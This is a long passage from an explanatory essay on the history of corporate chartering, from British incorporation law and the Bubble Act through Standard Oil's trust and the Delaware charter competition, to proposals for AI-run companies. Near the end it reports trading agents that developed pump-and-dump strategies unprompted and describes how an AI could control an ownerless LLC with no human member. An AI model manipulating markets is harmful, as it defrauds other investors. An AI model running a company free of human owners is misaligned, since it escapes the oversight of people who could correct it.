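Until 1844, British promoters could get corporate status only from the Crown, by charter, or from Parliament, by private act. Because Britain had one Parliament, they could not seek better terms from another legislature, as American promoters could in another state. Yet by the second half of the nineteenth century, Britain had arguably the most liberal general incorporation law in the world, according to *Contractual Freedom and the Evolution of Corporate Control in Britain* (Guinnane, Harris and Lamoreaux, 2014). Britain is therefore a useful test of the idea that legislatures gave up their limits on corporations because they had to compete for companies.

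### Getting a charter or a private act

Promoters who wanted a royal charter petitioned the Crown, whose law officers advised on whether to grant it. *Law, politics and the governance of English and Scottish joint-stock companies, 1600–1850* (Freeman, Pearson and Taylor, 2013) reports that by 1750 promoters usually went to Parliament instead if their company needed to take land from unwilling owners or charge tolls.

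Canal promoters had to publish a notice in the *London Gazette*, the government's official newspaper, and then get a bill through both houses of Parliament. Tring Local History's *The Grand Junction Canal* calls this process an often long and expensive legal wrangle. Landowners and rival carriers fought many of the bills fiercely, according to UK Parliament's *Canal Acts*, and a Commons transcript of their evidence against one canal survives from 1789. Rossi, in *Companies and Company Law in England, 16th to 19th Centuries*, thinks the unofficial fees for incorporation may have been too high for a small partnership but not for a medium-sized one.

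Promoters also needed support in the Commons. In 1824 the Radical MP Joseph Hume said that every new company needed some members of Parliament among its subscribers to get its bill passed. Another MP said that promoters commonly reserved shares for members. Taylor (2002), in *'Wealth Makes Worship'*, shows that Parliament did little about this. Hume wanted to keep members with a financial interest in a bill off the committee that considered it. George Canning, a minister, preferred to leave the matter to members' sense of honour, and Robert Peel, another minister, thought a ban would only make the influence secret.

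In 1836 the Commons disallowed one MP's vote for a railway in which he had subscribed for shares. He complained that five directors of the Dublin Steam Packet Company had voted on their own company's bill the evening before and nobody had objected. In New York, the law had at least barred legislators from voting on charters in which they had an interest.

Scotland had its own parliament until the union with England abolished it in 1707. Between 1641 and 1693 that parliament passed several acts that let partners in textiles, fishing and foreign trade incorporate without further formality. Freeman, Pearson and Taylor think these may have been the world's first general incorporation acts. But companies that wanted monopoly privileges still asked for special acts, much as American companies did two centuries later.

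### The Bubble Act

The Bubble Act of 1720 made it illegal to act as a corporation, or to issue or transfer shares, without authority from Parliament or the Crown. Harris (2000) explains in *The Bubble Act, Its Passage, and Its Effects* that legal historians have mostly seen it as a reactionary law meant to hold back the joint-stock company. (A joint-stock company is one whose members own shares in a common fund, whether or not it has a charter.) Historians in the 1930s, notably H. A. Shannon and Bishop Carleton Hunt, blamed the act for frustrating business for more than a century.

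*The Bubble Act* (Harris, 1994) offers a different explanation. In sources from the time, Harris found direct evidence that the South Sea Company was involved in getting the act passed. The company was running a scheme to convert the national debt into its own shares, and it did not want other ventures competing for investors' money. The timing fits this explanation well, because Parliament passed the act near the height of the boom and so can't have been responding to the crash.

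The Bubble Act of 1720, which Parliament passed as a favour to one company, may have done little lasting harm to others. Freeman and colleagues report only one prosecution under it before 1800. In 1783 the Phoenix Fire Office, an insurer with 89 shareholders, applied for a charter. The attorney general turned it down, but he did not call the business illegal and told the promoters that a "voluntary partnership" would be an easy way to proceed. Charters did become harder to get after 1720, though tight money and an economic depression also discouraged new companies.

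The Bubble Act seems to have mattered most near the end of its life. Guinnane and colleagues write that a series of hostile court decisions in the 1810s almost halted the formation of unchartered companies. Yet in the sample they cite, the total number of companies formed, chartered and unchartered, fell only from 45 in the first decade of the century to 41 in the second. Many promoters probably responded by asking Parliament for acts of their own, since Guinnane and colleagues also describe a deluge of petitions. On this evidence, the Bubble Act hindered joint-stock business, at times seriously, but did not stop it for a century.

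### Companies held together by a trust deed

Promoters who could not get a charter, or did not think one worth the trouble, had a lawyer set up a substitute. According to Rossi, the founders signed a first agreement, invited other people to invest, and then drew up a longer contract called a deed of settlement. The deed divided the capital into shares, created a board and general meetings, and put the company's property in the hands of a few trustees, with a procedure for replacing them.

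| What the members wanted | What the deed could achieve |
|---|---|
| Property that would outlast any member | The trustees held the property, and new trustees could take over from old ones |
| Lawsuits without naming every member | The trustees could sue and be sued, though cases in Chancery, the court that enforced trusts, could be expensive |
| Protection from members' private creditors | A member's creditors could not force the trustees to sell the business |
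| Shares that members could sell | A member could assign his share to a buyer, but this was more complicated than a simple transfer, and its legality was doubtful |
| Limited liability | Members could agree on limits among themselves, but these did not bind outsiders |

The last row shows the main weakness. Insurers commonly wrote a limit on liability into each policy, but a company could not agree one with everyone it dealt with. For example, its written promise to pay might pass to a stranger who had never agreed to any limit. If the company failed, its members could be ruined. But Rossi notes that this danger was often theoretical, because creditors had so much trouble collecting from shareholders.

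Freeman and colleagues collected the constitutions of 365 English companies formed between 1720 and 1844, of which 141 were unincorporated. All 50 canal companies, 41 railways and 28 water companies were corporations, while all 39 banks and 43 of the 44 insurers were unincorporated. Canal companies had to go to Parliament because they needed the power to take other people's land, which a trust deed could not give them. Insurers did not need that power, so they could operate without incorporating. In Scotland, where the law already treated a partnership as a separate person, two thirds of the companies studied were unincorporated.

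New York had outlawed unchartered banking. In Britain, by contrast, the government could refuse an insurer's petition for a charter, as it did with the Phoenix, but the insurer could open anyway. Refusing charters was therefore a weak way to control any business that did not need land.

### Repeal and the letters patent acts

In 1824 and 1825 promoters announced 624 new companies. MPs with mining interests formed a committee and pressed ministers not to take a hard line. Peter Moore, an MP, introduced a bill that would have repealed the Bubble Act's vague prohibitions and made promoters legally responsible to their investors. The government instead passed its own bill in 1825, which repealed the prohibitions but left out Moore's protections for investors. In *Political economy, interest groups, legal institutions*, Harris (1997) argues that concern for the public benefit can't explain the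 repeal by itself, and that interest groups and the culture of the courts also mattered.

The boom collapsed within months. By 1827 only 127 of the 624 companies still existed. Their shareholders had paid in £15.2 million for shares that were now worth £9.3 million, and the companies could still demand another £87.6 million from them.

Repeal also left the legal position of unchartered companies unclear. The attorney general said the common law would govern them again, but some judges thought the common law forbade them too. In 1837 a court held that the Anglo-American Gold Mining Company was illegal because it had issued freely transferable shares without the King's charter.

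The 1825 act let the Crown grant charters that left members liable for their company's debts. The Board of Trade, the government department that handled charter requests, received 30 applications by 1834 and granted eight. An 1834 act let the Crown give companies some corporate powers by letters patent, a formal grant that fell short of full incorporation. The most important power was the right to sue and be sued in the name of an officer.

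The Board still wanted to protect ordinary partnerships from privileged competitors. It decided to grant letters patent mainly to businesses that were too risky for a few rich people or needed more capital than they could provide. In 1835 it refused a Birmingham fire insurer because the company's proposed capital, £7,986, was "so very small". In 1837 it agreed to a grant for the Union Plate Glass Company of Manchester, which planned to raise £180,000, on condition that shareholders had paid in at least half, or £90,000. The company asked whether £24,700 would be enough. The Board answered that a business which could run on so little should be left to individuals.

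American legislatures capped a corporation's capital, while Britain's Board of Trade rejected companies that had too little. Both were deciding what size of business justified incorporation, and both had to trust the capital figure that the promoters supplied.

Another act in 1837 let the Board include limited liability in its grants. It also ended a shareholder's liability once the company had registered the sale of his shares, whereas before he could remain liable for up to three years. But the Board stayed just as strict. That year a barrister, Henry Bellenden Ker, recommended that large partnerships automatically get the right to sue when they registered, but the government refused to give up its discretion.

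### Registration and limited liability

Seven years later Parliament gave up most of that discretion. The Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, which followed a report by William Gladstone, let most companies incorporate by registering with a government office. They registered provisionally while getting started, and then completely. The act also required partnerships with more than 25 members to register, so large new businesses could no longer use a trust deed instead.

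Taylor argues that Parliament passed this act mainly to prevent fraud, and that few people had become more enthusiastic about companies. The act's terms support his argument. Companies had to disclose a good deal of information and follow a standard system of governance, and their shareholders still had unlimited liability. Parliament was more cautious about banks, and the *Joint Stock Banks Act 1844* (Irish Statute Book) still required a new joint-stock bank to obtain letters patent.

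Businesspeople kept campaigning for limited liability, and Parliament granted it in two steps:

| Act | Limited liability | Financial disclosure | Internal governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1844 | Not available | Required | Set by the act |
| 1855 | Available to registered companies that met certain financial conditions | Required | Set by the 1844 act |
| 1856 | Available to any registered company | No longer required | Left to each company |

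The 1856 act let seven or more people incorporate for "any lawful Purpose". According to Rossi, it also almost entirely abolished an old restriction on land for companies. Since 1391, English law had generally forbidden corporations to acquire land without permission, which usually covered only as much land as their business required.

Robert Lowe, the minister who introduced the act, believed that the state should leave business arrangements to the market. The act included a model set of rules for running a company, but any company could replace them with its own. Lowe said the state had no wish to "force constitutions upon these little republics".

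The Companies Act of 1862 consolidated the law along the same lines. Most of its 212 sections covered companies' formation, debts and closure. A company had to hold one general meeting a year, but its own rules could determine what happened there. Shareholders could change those rules by a three-quarters vote at one meeting and a majority at the next. They could not change the company's objects, as the *Ashbury* case showed.

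The model rules in the 1862 act protected small investors fairly well. Large shareholders got fewer votes per share, members could inspect the accounts, and directors needed approval from the general meeting to pay a dividend. Few founders wanted these protections. Guinnane and colleagues read the rules of 42 companies that registered in 1892 and found that 33 had dropped the limits on large shareholders' votes. The same number allowed a general meeting to go ahead with five members or fewer, so the directors could sometimes hold one almost by themselves. Publicly traded companies were no more generous to small investors, and investors put little pressure on them to change.

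This casts some doubt on the idea that investors will replace the limits a legislature removes. According to Guinnane and colleagues, shareholders accepted a passive role in exchange for the chance of high returns. If so, shareholders had little interest in restraining the directors, at least while business was good.

### How many companies registered, and how many lasted

*The Private Origins of the Private Company* (Harris 2009) reports that about 720 companies were known in the London market in 1843. In the first 14 months of the new system, 1,639 companies registered provisionally. But many never completed the second stage because they could not raise the money or did not bother, and in 1856 there were only 956 fully registered companies.

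Company registrations averaged 445 a year between 1856 and 1869, according to figures Harris takes partly from Shannon, and 3,661 a year in the 1890s. Population growth explains little of this increase, since registrations per person rose thirteenfold between 1860 and 1900.

Most of the newly registered companies were small. Those that registered in the 1860s after the new act planned to raise £170,188 on average, but the average for those that registered in 1900–1907 was £33,519. Harris argues that nobody in 1844 had expected small firms to incorporate. Once they could do so cheaply, family businesses and even sole owners incorporated, using nominal shareholders to reach the minimum of seven. Parliament formally recognised the private company only in 1907.

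Many of these companies did not last. In Guinnane and colleagues' sample of 54 companies registered in 1892, 26 started with exactly seven shareholders, and only ten of those 26 still existed in 1897. Their survival rate was higher than that of the companies promoted in 1824–5, but many of the earlier companies were only ever announced, so the comparison is unfair to them.

### Britain without charter competition

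Britain gave up its limits on companies faster than the American states did, although Parliament had no rival legislatures. Butler's argument that the states gave up their limits because companies could go elsewhere would suggest that Britain should have kept its limits for longer. Parliament gave companies almost complete freedom over their internal affairs in 1856, 13 years before *Paul v. Virginia* and 19 years before New Jersey's broad general law. None of the British acts from 1844 to 1862 distinguished between companies according to their capital, while Massachusetts and Pennsylvania, which did have rivals, kept capital ceilings for some of their companies into the twentieth century.

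Guinnane and colleagues add that British law resembled continental European law more than American law in how freely it let companies write their own rules. American states had more competition than Britain or continental Europe, and their laws were more prescriptive.

The competition theory can reasonably explain 1844 if the lawyers who drafted trust deeds count as Parliament's rivals, since companies that the government refused could operate without its permission anyway. It does not explain why Parliament removed most of the conditions in 1856, when it faced less competition from trust deeds because the law already required large partnerships to register. Businesses could also have incorporated abroad, so Britain is not a perfect test of the theory.

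Taylor argues that Britain moved to registration because people changed their minds about what a company was. In the 1830s the Board of Trade treated corporate powers as a privilege that needed a public justification. By the 1850s many politicians saw them as a private right that the state could not fairly withhold. Lowe's belief in free markets and years of business lobbying also contributed to the change.

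Britain shows that a legislature can abandon its limits on companies without competition from another jurisdiction, though one country's example can't show that competition was unimportant in America. If only a national government could grant charters, companies couldn't shop around between states. That government would still have to resist the companies' lobbying and ministers who agreed with them.

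## How firms escaped: trusts, New Jersey and charter competition

American promoters could look for better terms in another state, but Standard Oil's owners first got around their charter limits with a private contract. The 1882 contract combined about 40 companies into one business without changing any of their charters. After state courts attacked this arrangement, many combinations moved to New Jersey, which let one corporation own the others.

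### Nine trustees and forty companies

Standard Oil began as an Ohio corporation with a refinery in Cleveland. In 1870 it had about 4 percent of the country's refining capacity, according to Lamoreaux (2023) in *Antimonopoly and State Regulation of Corporations in the Gilded Age*. By 1873 it had taken over its Cleveland competitors and was moving on to the rest of the industry, but Ohio law gave it no easy way to manage what it acquired. An Ohio corporation could not own stock in another corporation, and mergers were difficult, especially with companies from other states. Under the common law a merger generally needed every shareholder's consent, so a single holdout could make the merger much more expensive. Standard's owners could have bought the other companies' shares personally, but this would have tied up a large part of their wealth.

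Their lawyers adapted the voting trust, a contract in which shareholders let trustees vote their stock. Courts already accepted voting trusts as a way to keep one company's management stable. Standard used one to control many companies at once:

1. The shareholders of each company transferred their stock to nine trustees, most of them Standard's own officers.
2. In return, the trustees gave them trust certificates, which paid dividends out of the combined profits.
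3. The trustees voted all the stock, so they could choose every company's directors.
4. Those directors ran the companies as parts of one business, closing some refineries and expanding others.

Suppose an Ohio refinery, a Pennsylvania pipeline and a New York barrel factory have each issued $1 million of stock, the most their charters allow. Their shareholders transfer all $3 million of stock to the same nine trustees and receive $3 million of trust certificates in return. The trustees now run an enterprise with three times the capital that any one of the charters allows, in three industries and three states, although none of the companies has issued a new share, changed its business or left its state. The trust has no charter of its own, so no legislature has limited its capital, purpose or duration.

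The certificates also kept the owners' interests aligned, whereas the interests of shareholders in sister companies could diverge. A certificate holder gained from the closure of one refinery if it raised total profits.

By the early 1880s Standard Oil controlled about 90 percent of the country's refiners. Other industries copied its trust, and most of the large sugar refiners formed one in 1887. The trust agreements remained secret until 1888, when a New York senate committee questioned John D. Rockefeller, Standard's leader, and the heads of other trusts.

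### What New York and Ohio won

The states' most effective response to the trusts was to enforce the old charter limits. In a quo warranto suit, a prosecutor only had to show that joining a trust was beyond a company's powers, not that the trust had restrained trade. Lamoreaux finds that states usually won these cases.

New York's attorney general sued the North River Sugar Refining Company, whose refinery the sugar trust had closed. In 1890 the state's highest court upheld a judgment revoking the company's charter. It reasoned that the company had given up control of its own affairs and in effect entered a partnership with other corporations, which its charter did not allow. The court did not decide whether the trust was an illegal monopoly. The trust's owners reorganised the following year as the American Sugar Refining Company, a New Jersey corporation.

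Ohio Attorney General David Watson found Standard's trust agreement in the appendix of a legal treatise and asked the state supreme court to dissolve the company. Standard replied that it had signed nothing, because its shareholders had made the agreement as individuals. In 1892 the court rejected this defence, reasoning that if all of a company's shareholders put it under the trustees' control, they were acting for the company. But the state had missed a five-year deadline for seeking forfeiture of the charter, so the court only ordered Standard of Ohio to leave the trust.

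The trustees announced that they would dissolve the trust and exchange certificates for stock in the underlying companies. Each certificate was worth a tiny fraction of a share in each of 20 companies, so small investors had little reason to exchange theirs. The trustees exchanged their own certificates, continued to vote the stock behind the unexchanged ones, and ran the business much as before. In 1899 Standard's owners put the companies under a New Jersey corporation.

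These suits made trusts legally risky, which is more than most earlier attempts to enforce charter limits had achieved. But they did not break up the businesses, because the same owners could combine them again in another way. For lasting results, a legislature would have needed an order that restricted the owners as well as the company.

### A corporation that owns corporations

The obvious replacement for a trust was a holding company, a corporation whose main asset is the stock of other corporations, but most states did not allow them. In 1887 promoters formed the Chicago Gas Trust Company, an ordinary Illinois corporation despite its name, to buy the stock of the city's competing gas companies. Illinois's attorney general, whose legal staff consisted of one clerk, sued with financial help from a local civic association. In 1889 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that buying control of other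 companies was not a lawful corporate purpose.

New Jersey had already begun to remove this obstacle. On April 17, 1888, it passed one law that made mergers easier and another that let corporations own one another's stock in certain cases. *New Jersey Corporate Chartermongering, 1875–1929* (Grandy, 1989) cites further acts on stock ownership and mergers in 1893, including a general power to hold stock.

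A New Jersey company could now issue $3 million of its own stock and exchange it for the shares of the refinery, the pipeline and the barrel factory. The investors would be in much the same position as under the trust, but a state would have permitted the combination.

| | Trust | New Jersey holding company |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds the companies' stock | Trustees | A corporation |
| What investors receive | Trust certificates | Shares in the holding company |
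| Where the power to combine comes from | A private contract | A statute and a charter |
| The state's main line of attack | Show that a member company exceeded its charter | Show that the combination broke an antitrust law |

A holding company could also control a business without buying all of it. Suppose a refinery has $8 million of voting stock. A holding company buys just over half for about $4 million, which it raises by selling its own stock. A second holding company buys just over half of that stock for about $2 million, raised the same way. An investor can then control the second company, and through it the refinery, for slightly more than $1 million. Each additional holding company halves the amount needed, though investors might demand a discount for shares that carry so little influence.

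New Jersey's 1896 revision included this freedom and removed the older limits. Jerneck (2015), in *Taxing Conditions*, calls it the first modern corporate law. A company could last forever, carry on any lawful business and own stock in other companies, and its investors had limited liability. Yablon, in *The historical race competition for corporate charters*, shows that in 1881 and 1882 New Jersey already had more incorporations than Pennsylvania or any other state for which he has figures. Several trusts, including the rubber and cotton oil combinations, had also incorporated there before 1896. Law professors nonetheless often teach that the 1896 act started New Jersey's rise.

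New Jersey charged incorporation fees and an annual franchise tax, which firms paid to keep their corporate status. In 1896 its governor described the state as "practically out of debt", and it had no statewide taxes. By 1905 it was returning some school tax money to local governments. Jerneck finds that New Jersey had not had the financial crises that other scholars treat as the cause of permissive corporate law, and argues that politicians came to depend on taxes from corporations and so became more likely to protect them.

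### Why other states could not keep the companies out

Ohio could set the terms on which a New Jersey corporation did business there. The basic rule came from *Bank of Augusta v. Earle* (1839). A Georgia bank had bought bills of exchange, which are written orders to pay money, in Mobile, Alabama. Joseph Earle refused to pay them, arguing that a Georgia corporation had no power to make contracts in Alabama. The U.S. Supreme Court held that although a corporation "must dwell in the place of its creation", it could do business in another state with that state's permission, which the Court presumed if the state was silent.

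An 1888 case about a mining company confirmed the rule of *Paul v. Virginia* that a state could refuse to let an out-of-state corporation do business there, or could set conditions on its permission. But the rule had a large exception for interstate commerce, which the Constitution's commerce clause puts under Congress's authority. Ohio might have kept a New Jersey corporation from opening a refinery in Cleveland, but the company could still have sold oil to Ohio customers from a refinery in another state.

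Holding companies made it even harder for a state to exclude out-of-state corporations. The Cleveland refinery could remain an Ohio corporation and obey every Ohio rule while a New Jersey parent owned its stock. Courts generally did not treat stock ownership alone as doing business in Ohio, so a law that applied to out-of-state corporations doing business there might not cover the parent, even though it controlled the refinery.

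Courts generally apply the law of the state that chartered a corporation to its internal affairs, such as shareholders' votes and directors' duties. This spares a company from following conflicting rules for the same election. It also lets owners choose the law that governs their company's management without moving a factory or an office.

Lamoreaux argues that historians have made the other states sound too helpless. From 1874, Arkansas's constitution gave foreign corporations (those chartered elsewhere) no greater powers than similar local companies. By the turn of the century, all seven industrial states she studied had comparable rules. Illinois required foreign corporations to swear that they did not belong to an anticompetitive combination. Massachusetts could hold a foreign corporation's officers personally liable for its debts if they lied in its official filings.

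Some states enforced such rules vigorously. Texas expelled Waters-Pierce, a Missouri oil company tied to Standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the decision in 1900. The company returned after claiming to have cut its ties to Standard. Texas sued, won a fine of about $1.6 million and expelled the company again in 1909. In the 1920s the Kansas board that licensed out-of-state corporations refused a licence to the Ku Klux Klan, which had a Georgia charter.

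Not every state copied New Jersey quickly. According to a Massachusetts report that Lamoreaux uses, only six states had passed laws letting corporations own other corporations' stock by 1903, and only 13 had made mergers easier. Twenty-two still limited how long a company could last, and seven still capped its capital. By 1915, on Jerneck's count, 22 states had permitted such ownership and 24 had passed antitrust laws, so some states loosened their corporation laws while using antitrust law to restrict monopoly.

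This is good evidence against a general race to remove regulation, but weaker evidence that the surviving charter limits restrained the largest companies, because those companies needed only one permissive state. An Ohio combination that objected to Ohio's rules could reorganise under a New Jersey parent, so Ohio's statute could lose much of its practical effect even if the state never changed it.

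Politics also affected enforcement. Lamoreaux finds that prosecutions declined most in the states where large companies had invested the most in plants. Fear that companies would leave does not fully explain this pattern, because plants such as refineries are hard to move. New York, where many combinations had their headquarters, was generally reluctant to sue. Its case against the American Ice Company began with a newspaper publisher's complaint in 1900 and ended with the company's expulsion in 1911. Western states, where farmers had more political power, tended to pursue combinations for longer.

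### How New Jersey lost its lead to Delaware

By 1902 companies were advertising incorporation services in lawyers' trade magazines. Yablon quotes an advertisement for South Dakota that read, "This beats New Jersey." Another promoted Delaware's perpetual charters and low taxes, and a third claimed that Maine corporations had broader powers and paid less tax than those of rival states.

Until the late 1890s, Delaware was an unlikely competitor. Its 1831 constitution required a two-thirds vote of both houses for a special charter, let the legislature revoke the charter, and limited most companies' charters to 20 years. *A Home for Corporations* (Hanrahan, 2021) describes how legislators still spent much of their time on special charters after the state began passing general laws in 1875, while lobbyists pushed dubious charters through for a fee. The 1897 constitution ended special charters,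 and in 1899 Delaware adopted a general law that closely followed New Jersey's.

New York overtook New Jersey in total incorporations in 1901. By 1910 New York's annual total had quadrupled and Delaware's had almost tripled, while New Jersey's had fallen slightly. These counts show that New Jersey's position was weakening before it changed its law, but because they include small local businesses, they do not indicate where the largest companies went.

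In February 1913, two weeks before Governor Woodrow Wilson became president, New Jersey passed seven antitrust acts known as the Seven Sisters. Among other things, they barred New Jersey companies from buying competitors' stock to reduce competition. Companies could incorporate in Delaware instead, and New Jersey soon began to repeal the acts for fear of losing more revenue, but it did not recover its lead in incorporations. A state that depends on fees from companies that can leave has to consider how they will react to each new restriction.

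Delaware did not follow New Jersey in tightening its corporate law. Lamoreaux reports Roberta Romano's point that chartering revenue is a significant share of the budget only in a small state. Delaware therefore had more to lose than a large industrial state did. Grandy connects New Jersey's decline to changes in its economy. This fits this explanation, since a state with other things to tax loses less by offending the companies it charters.

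Delaware's later advantage came only partly from its statutes, which any state could copy. *Jurisdictional Competition and Corporate Law* emphasises the state's legal infrastructure. Delaware has a specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, whose judges decide cases without a jury, and more than a century of rulings that help lawyers predict what the court will do. Another state would find this body of precedent harder to copy than a statute, because it took so long to build up.

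### Whether competition served shareholders or managers

In 1974 William Cary, a former chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, argued that Delaware had won the competition for charters by favouring managers over shareholders. Managers usually propose where a company should incorporate, so a state that wants incorporation fees has a reason to please them. Ralph Winter replied in 1977 that investors would pay less for a company incorporated in a state that let managers exploit them. The company would then have more trouble raising money and might become a takeover target, which would give its managers a reason to choose better law.

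Economists have tried to test this by comparing share values. Robert Daines found that between 1981 and 1996 Delaware companies were worth more, relative to their assets, than similar companies elsewhere. Guhan Subramanian later found this advantage only among smaller companies, and it disappeared after 1996. The difference in value might also reflect what kind of company chooses Delaware. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found that states with laws protecting managers from takeovers were better at keeping their local companies, which supports Cary's view.

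The historical evidence is also mixed. Yablon notes that New Jersey protected managers more and required less disclosure than many other states. But its law was essentially the one that governs most public companies today. West Virginia and South Dakota charged low fees and gave promoters especially strong protection, yet neither became a leading charter state. If managers had cared only about avoiding responsibility, those states should have done better.

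Charter competition does not seem to have consistently harmed shareholders, although it has probably given managers some protections that shareholders would not have chosen. These findings would not be enough for a legislature that wanted to limit corporate power, because a monopoly can make its shareholders richer at the public's expense. Judged by share prices, its escape from charter limits would then look like a success.

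### Delaware, Texas and Nevada

Roughly two thirds of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, have Delaware charters. The state's lead is less secure than it was, and Verstein (2025) asks in *The Corporate Census* whether Nevada and Texas could end it.

The best-known departure was that of Tesla, Elon Musk's electric car company, after a lawsuit over his pay. In January 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled a pay package worth up to about $56 billion. She found that the directors who approved it were too close to Musk and that shareholders had not received full information. That June the shareholders voted to move Tesla's charter to Texas. Delaware's supreme court restored the package in December 2025, but Tesla was already a Texas corporation.

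Delaware, Nevada and Texas compete partly over how easily shareholders can sue. Under a 2025 Texas law, a public company can require shareholders to own up to 3 percent of its stock before they sue directors on its behalf. At a company worth $500 billion, that could be a $15 billion stake. Nevada generally makes directors personally liable only for intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Delaware responded in 2025 by making it easier for companies to protect deals with a controlling shareholder from legal challenge, for example by getting approval from a committee of independent directors.

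None of these states imposes capital caps, fixed terms or narrow lists of permitted businesses on ordinary corporations, so they do not need to compete by removing them. A state that reintroduced such limits on its own would probably lose charters long before it restrained a large company. The same incentive to attract charters could lead a small jurisdiction to court AI-run companies.

### Rules that apply wherever a company is chartered

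Congress could have solved the problem of competing states by requiring large companies to get a federal charter. Lawmakers seriously debated the idea in the early twentieth century, but Hamill explains that the states' control over incorporation was too well established by then. The federal government instead followed the states in regulating what companies did. It used commissions, antitrust law and, as Lamoreaux and Novak note, tax policy.

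Antitrust law was the most direct answer to the trusts. Kansas passed a law in 1889 against agreements and combinations that tended to prevent competition, whatever legal form they took. The federal Sherman Act followed in 1890, but at first it did little to stop holding companies. In 1895 the U.S. Supreme Court let American Sugar keep four Philadelphia refineries it had bought, because the court thought manufacturing was not interstate commerce.

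The Supreme Court's 1904 decision in *Northern Securities* showed that a New Jersey charter did not protect a combination from federal antitrust law. The financier J. P. Morgan and the railroad executive James J. Hill had created a New Jersey holding company to control two competing railroads. The company argued that its charter allowed it to own their stock. The court ruled by five votes to four that a state could not authorise a violation of federal law, and upheld an order that stopped the company from voting the railroads' shares.

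In 1911 the Supreme Court upheld the breakup of Standard Oil. The New Jersey parent had to distribute its subsidiaries' stock to its own shareholders, so Rockefeller, who held about a quarter of the parent, received about a quarter of its stake in each subsidiary. The order ended central control, but the same people owned all the separated companies at first. The order could also forbid them to rebuild the combination, which revoking one company's charter in the sugar case had not done.

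Tax laws still applied to companies that had moved their charters elsewhere. The Illinois secretary of state's office collected just over $21,000 in fees of every kind in 1887 and 1888. In 1905 and 1906 it collected about $613,000 from domestic corporations and $90,000 from foreign ones, meaning those chartered outside the state. Lamoreaux reports that by 1915, 33 states taxed foreign corporations for the privilege of doing business. Congress had begun taxing corporate income in 1909, regardless of where a company was chartered.

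Federal law later brought back some of the old limits for particular industries. A 1935 law broke up many pyramids of electric and gas companies and generally restricted each holding company to one connected system. A 1956 law limited the non-banking businesses that a company controlling several banks could own. These laws effectively limited purpose and structure, as the old charters had, but a company could not avoid them by getting a charter from another state.

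External rules have their own weaknesses. Enforcement costs money, and the affected companies can lobby to weaken the rules. In 1902 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Illinois antitrust law because it considered the law's exemption for farmers unconstitutional discrimination. Companies can also move abroad, although American law usually still applies when they sell to American customers.

Antitrust law also does not replace a capital cap. It restricts mergers and conduct that harm competition, but in 1920 the Supreme Court refused to break up U.S. Steel, explaining that "the law does not make mere size an offence". A company that grows by reinvesting its profits in new plants, as Ford did, may never make an acquisition that a prosecutor could challenge.

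## What the law now allows and proposes for AI-run companies

An owner who wants AI systems to run his business can already use an ordinary company. He can appoint whatever humans the law requires and let software set prices, choose suppliers and decide where to invest the profits. Officials in Delaware and Argentina want to create a new kind of company designed for AI managers. Under Delaware's draft, officials would approve each company individually, somewhat like the old special charters, but the draft sets no upper limit on size.

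### What present law requires

Every Delaware corporation needs a board of directors, and each director must be a natural person (a human being). But a board can have a single member and can appoint officers and agents to do the work. An owner could therefore make himself the only director and spend an hour a week approving what his AI systems had already decided. Directors have a duty to supervise, but if he owns all the shares, there is no other shareholder to sue him for neglecting it.

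A limited liability company, or LLC, gives its owners, called members, even more freedom. Members have limited liability and don't need a board. They set most of the company's rules in a contract called the operating agreement, which can commit the company to do whatever a computer program decides.

The law professor Shawn Bayern argued that someone could use this freedom to put a program in control of a company with no owner at all:

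1. A person forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. He adopts an operating agreement under which the company acts as a particular AI system determines.
3. He withdraws, which leaves the company without members but with the agreement still in force.

The program would control a legal person without being one itself. The third step is the weak point, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, often 90 days. Bayern argued that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. A judge might well decide that legislators never meant to allow ownerless companies, and no American court seems to have ruled on such a company.

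Bayern's idea reached a wider audience in 2023 through an essay in *Science* by Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, who runs the AI company Norm Ai. According to the summary in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), several states have no law that clearly stops an AI agent from running a company by itself. That does not mean these states permit it, and banks and suppliers might hesitate to deal with a company whose existence a court could later deny.

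An owner who wants to maximize growth doesn't need Bayern's third step. He wants to keep the company and its profits, and an ordinary LLC with himself as the member lets him do that.

### Shops run by AI systems

The best-known trials so far involve small shops. An AI agent called Luna has managed Andon Market, a retail store in San Francisco, since April 2026. Quinn (2026), in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*, reports that Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations, hires the human staff and writes monthly updates for the store's blog.

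In an earlier trial, the AI developer Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The model lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than they cost, gave discounts to people who asked for them, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that did not exist. In December 2025 Anthropic reported that newer models with better tools had mostly stopped losing money, though staff could still talk them into bad deals. AI systems have improved a great deal since then, so these results are weak evidence of what current ones could do.

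An AI manager can also make money in ways its owner never asked for. *How to Count AIs*, by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, cites a 2025 experiment by David Byrd in which AI agents trained to trade stocks developed pump-and-dump strategies without being told to, driving up a share's price before selling it to other investors. Large firms are already giving AI agents some access to markets. The chair of the Delaware committee behind the new proposal told a meeting in June that the investment bank Morgan Stanley was letting AI agents use its stock trading platforms, according to Spotlight Delaware.

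### Delaware's draft Artificial Intelligence Company

In July 2025 Delaware's governor signed a resolution directing the state's AI Commission to design a regulatory sandbox for AI agents (BillSponsor, *Delaware House Joint Resolution 7*, 2025). A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which businesses try something new under official supervision, often with exemptions from some of the usual rules. The resulting draft bill, the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (June 2, 2026), would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC), in which an AI agent manages the business for a single owner.

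A firm that wanted an AIC would go through four steps:

1. The firm, which must itself be a Delaware entity, applies to a committee. It describes the business, its risks and how it would close the business down, and lists any state rules from which it wants an exemption.
2. The committee normally decides within 30 days, with one possible extension of another 30.
3. If the committee approves, the firm files a certificate of formation, becomes the AIC's only member and puts in the required capital.
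4. The AI agent runs the company, keeping a signed record of every action it takes, and must complete the test within 24 months.

The committee would have ten voting members. The secretary of state, the attorney general, the chief justice and the chair of the AI Commission would serve because of the offices they hold. The governor would appoint four more members, and the secretary of state would appoint two. The secretary and the six appointees would therefore hold seven of the ten votes, and the appointees could lose their seats at any time. Four state legislators would attend without a vote.

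The table compares the draft with a typical American business charter of the 1820s.

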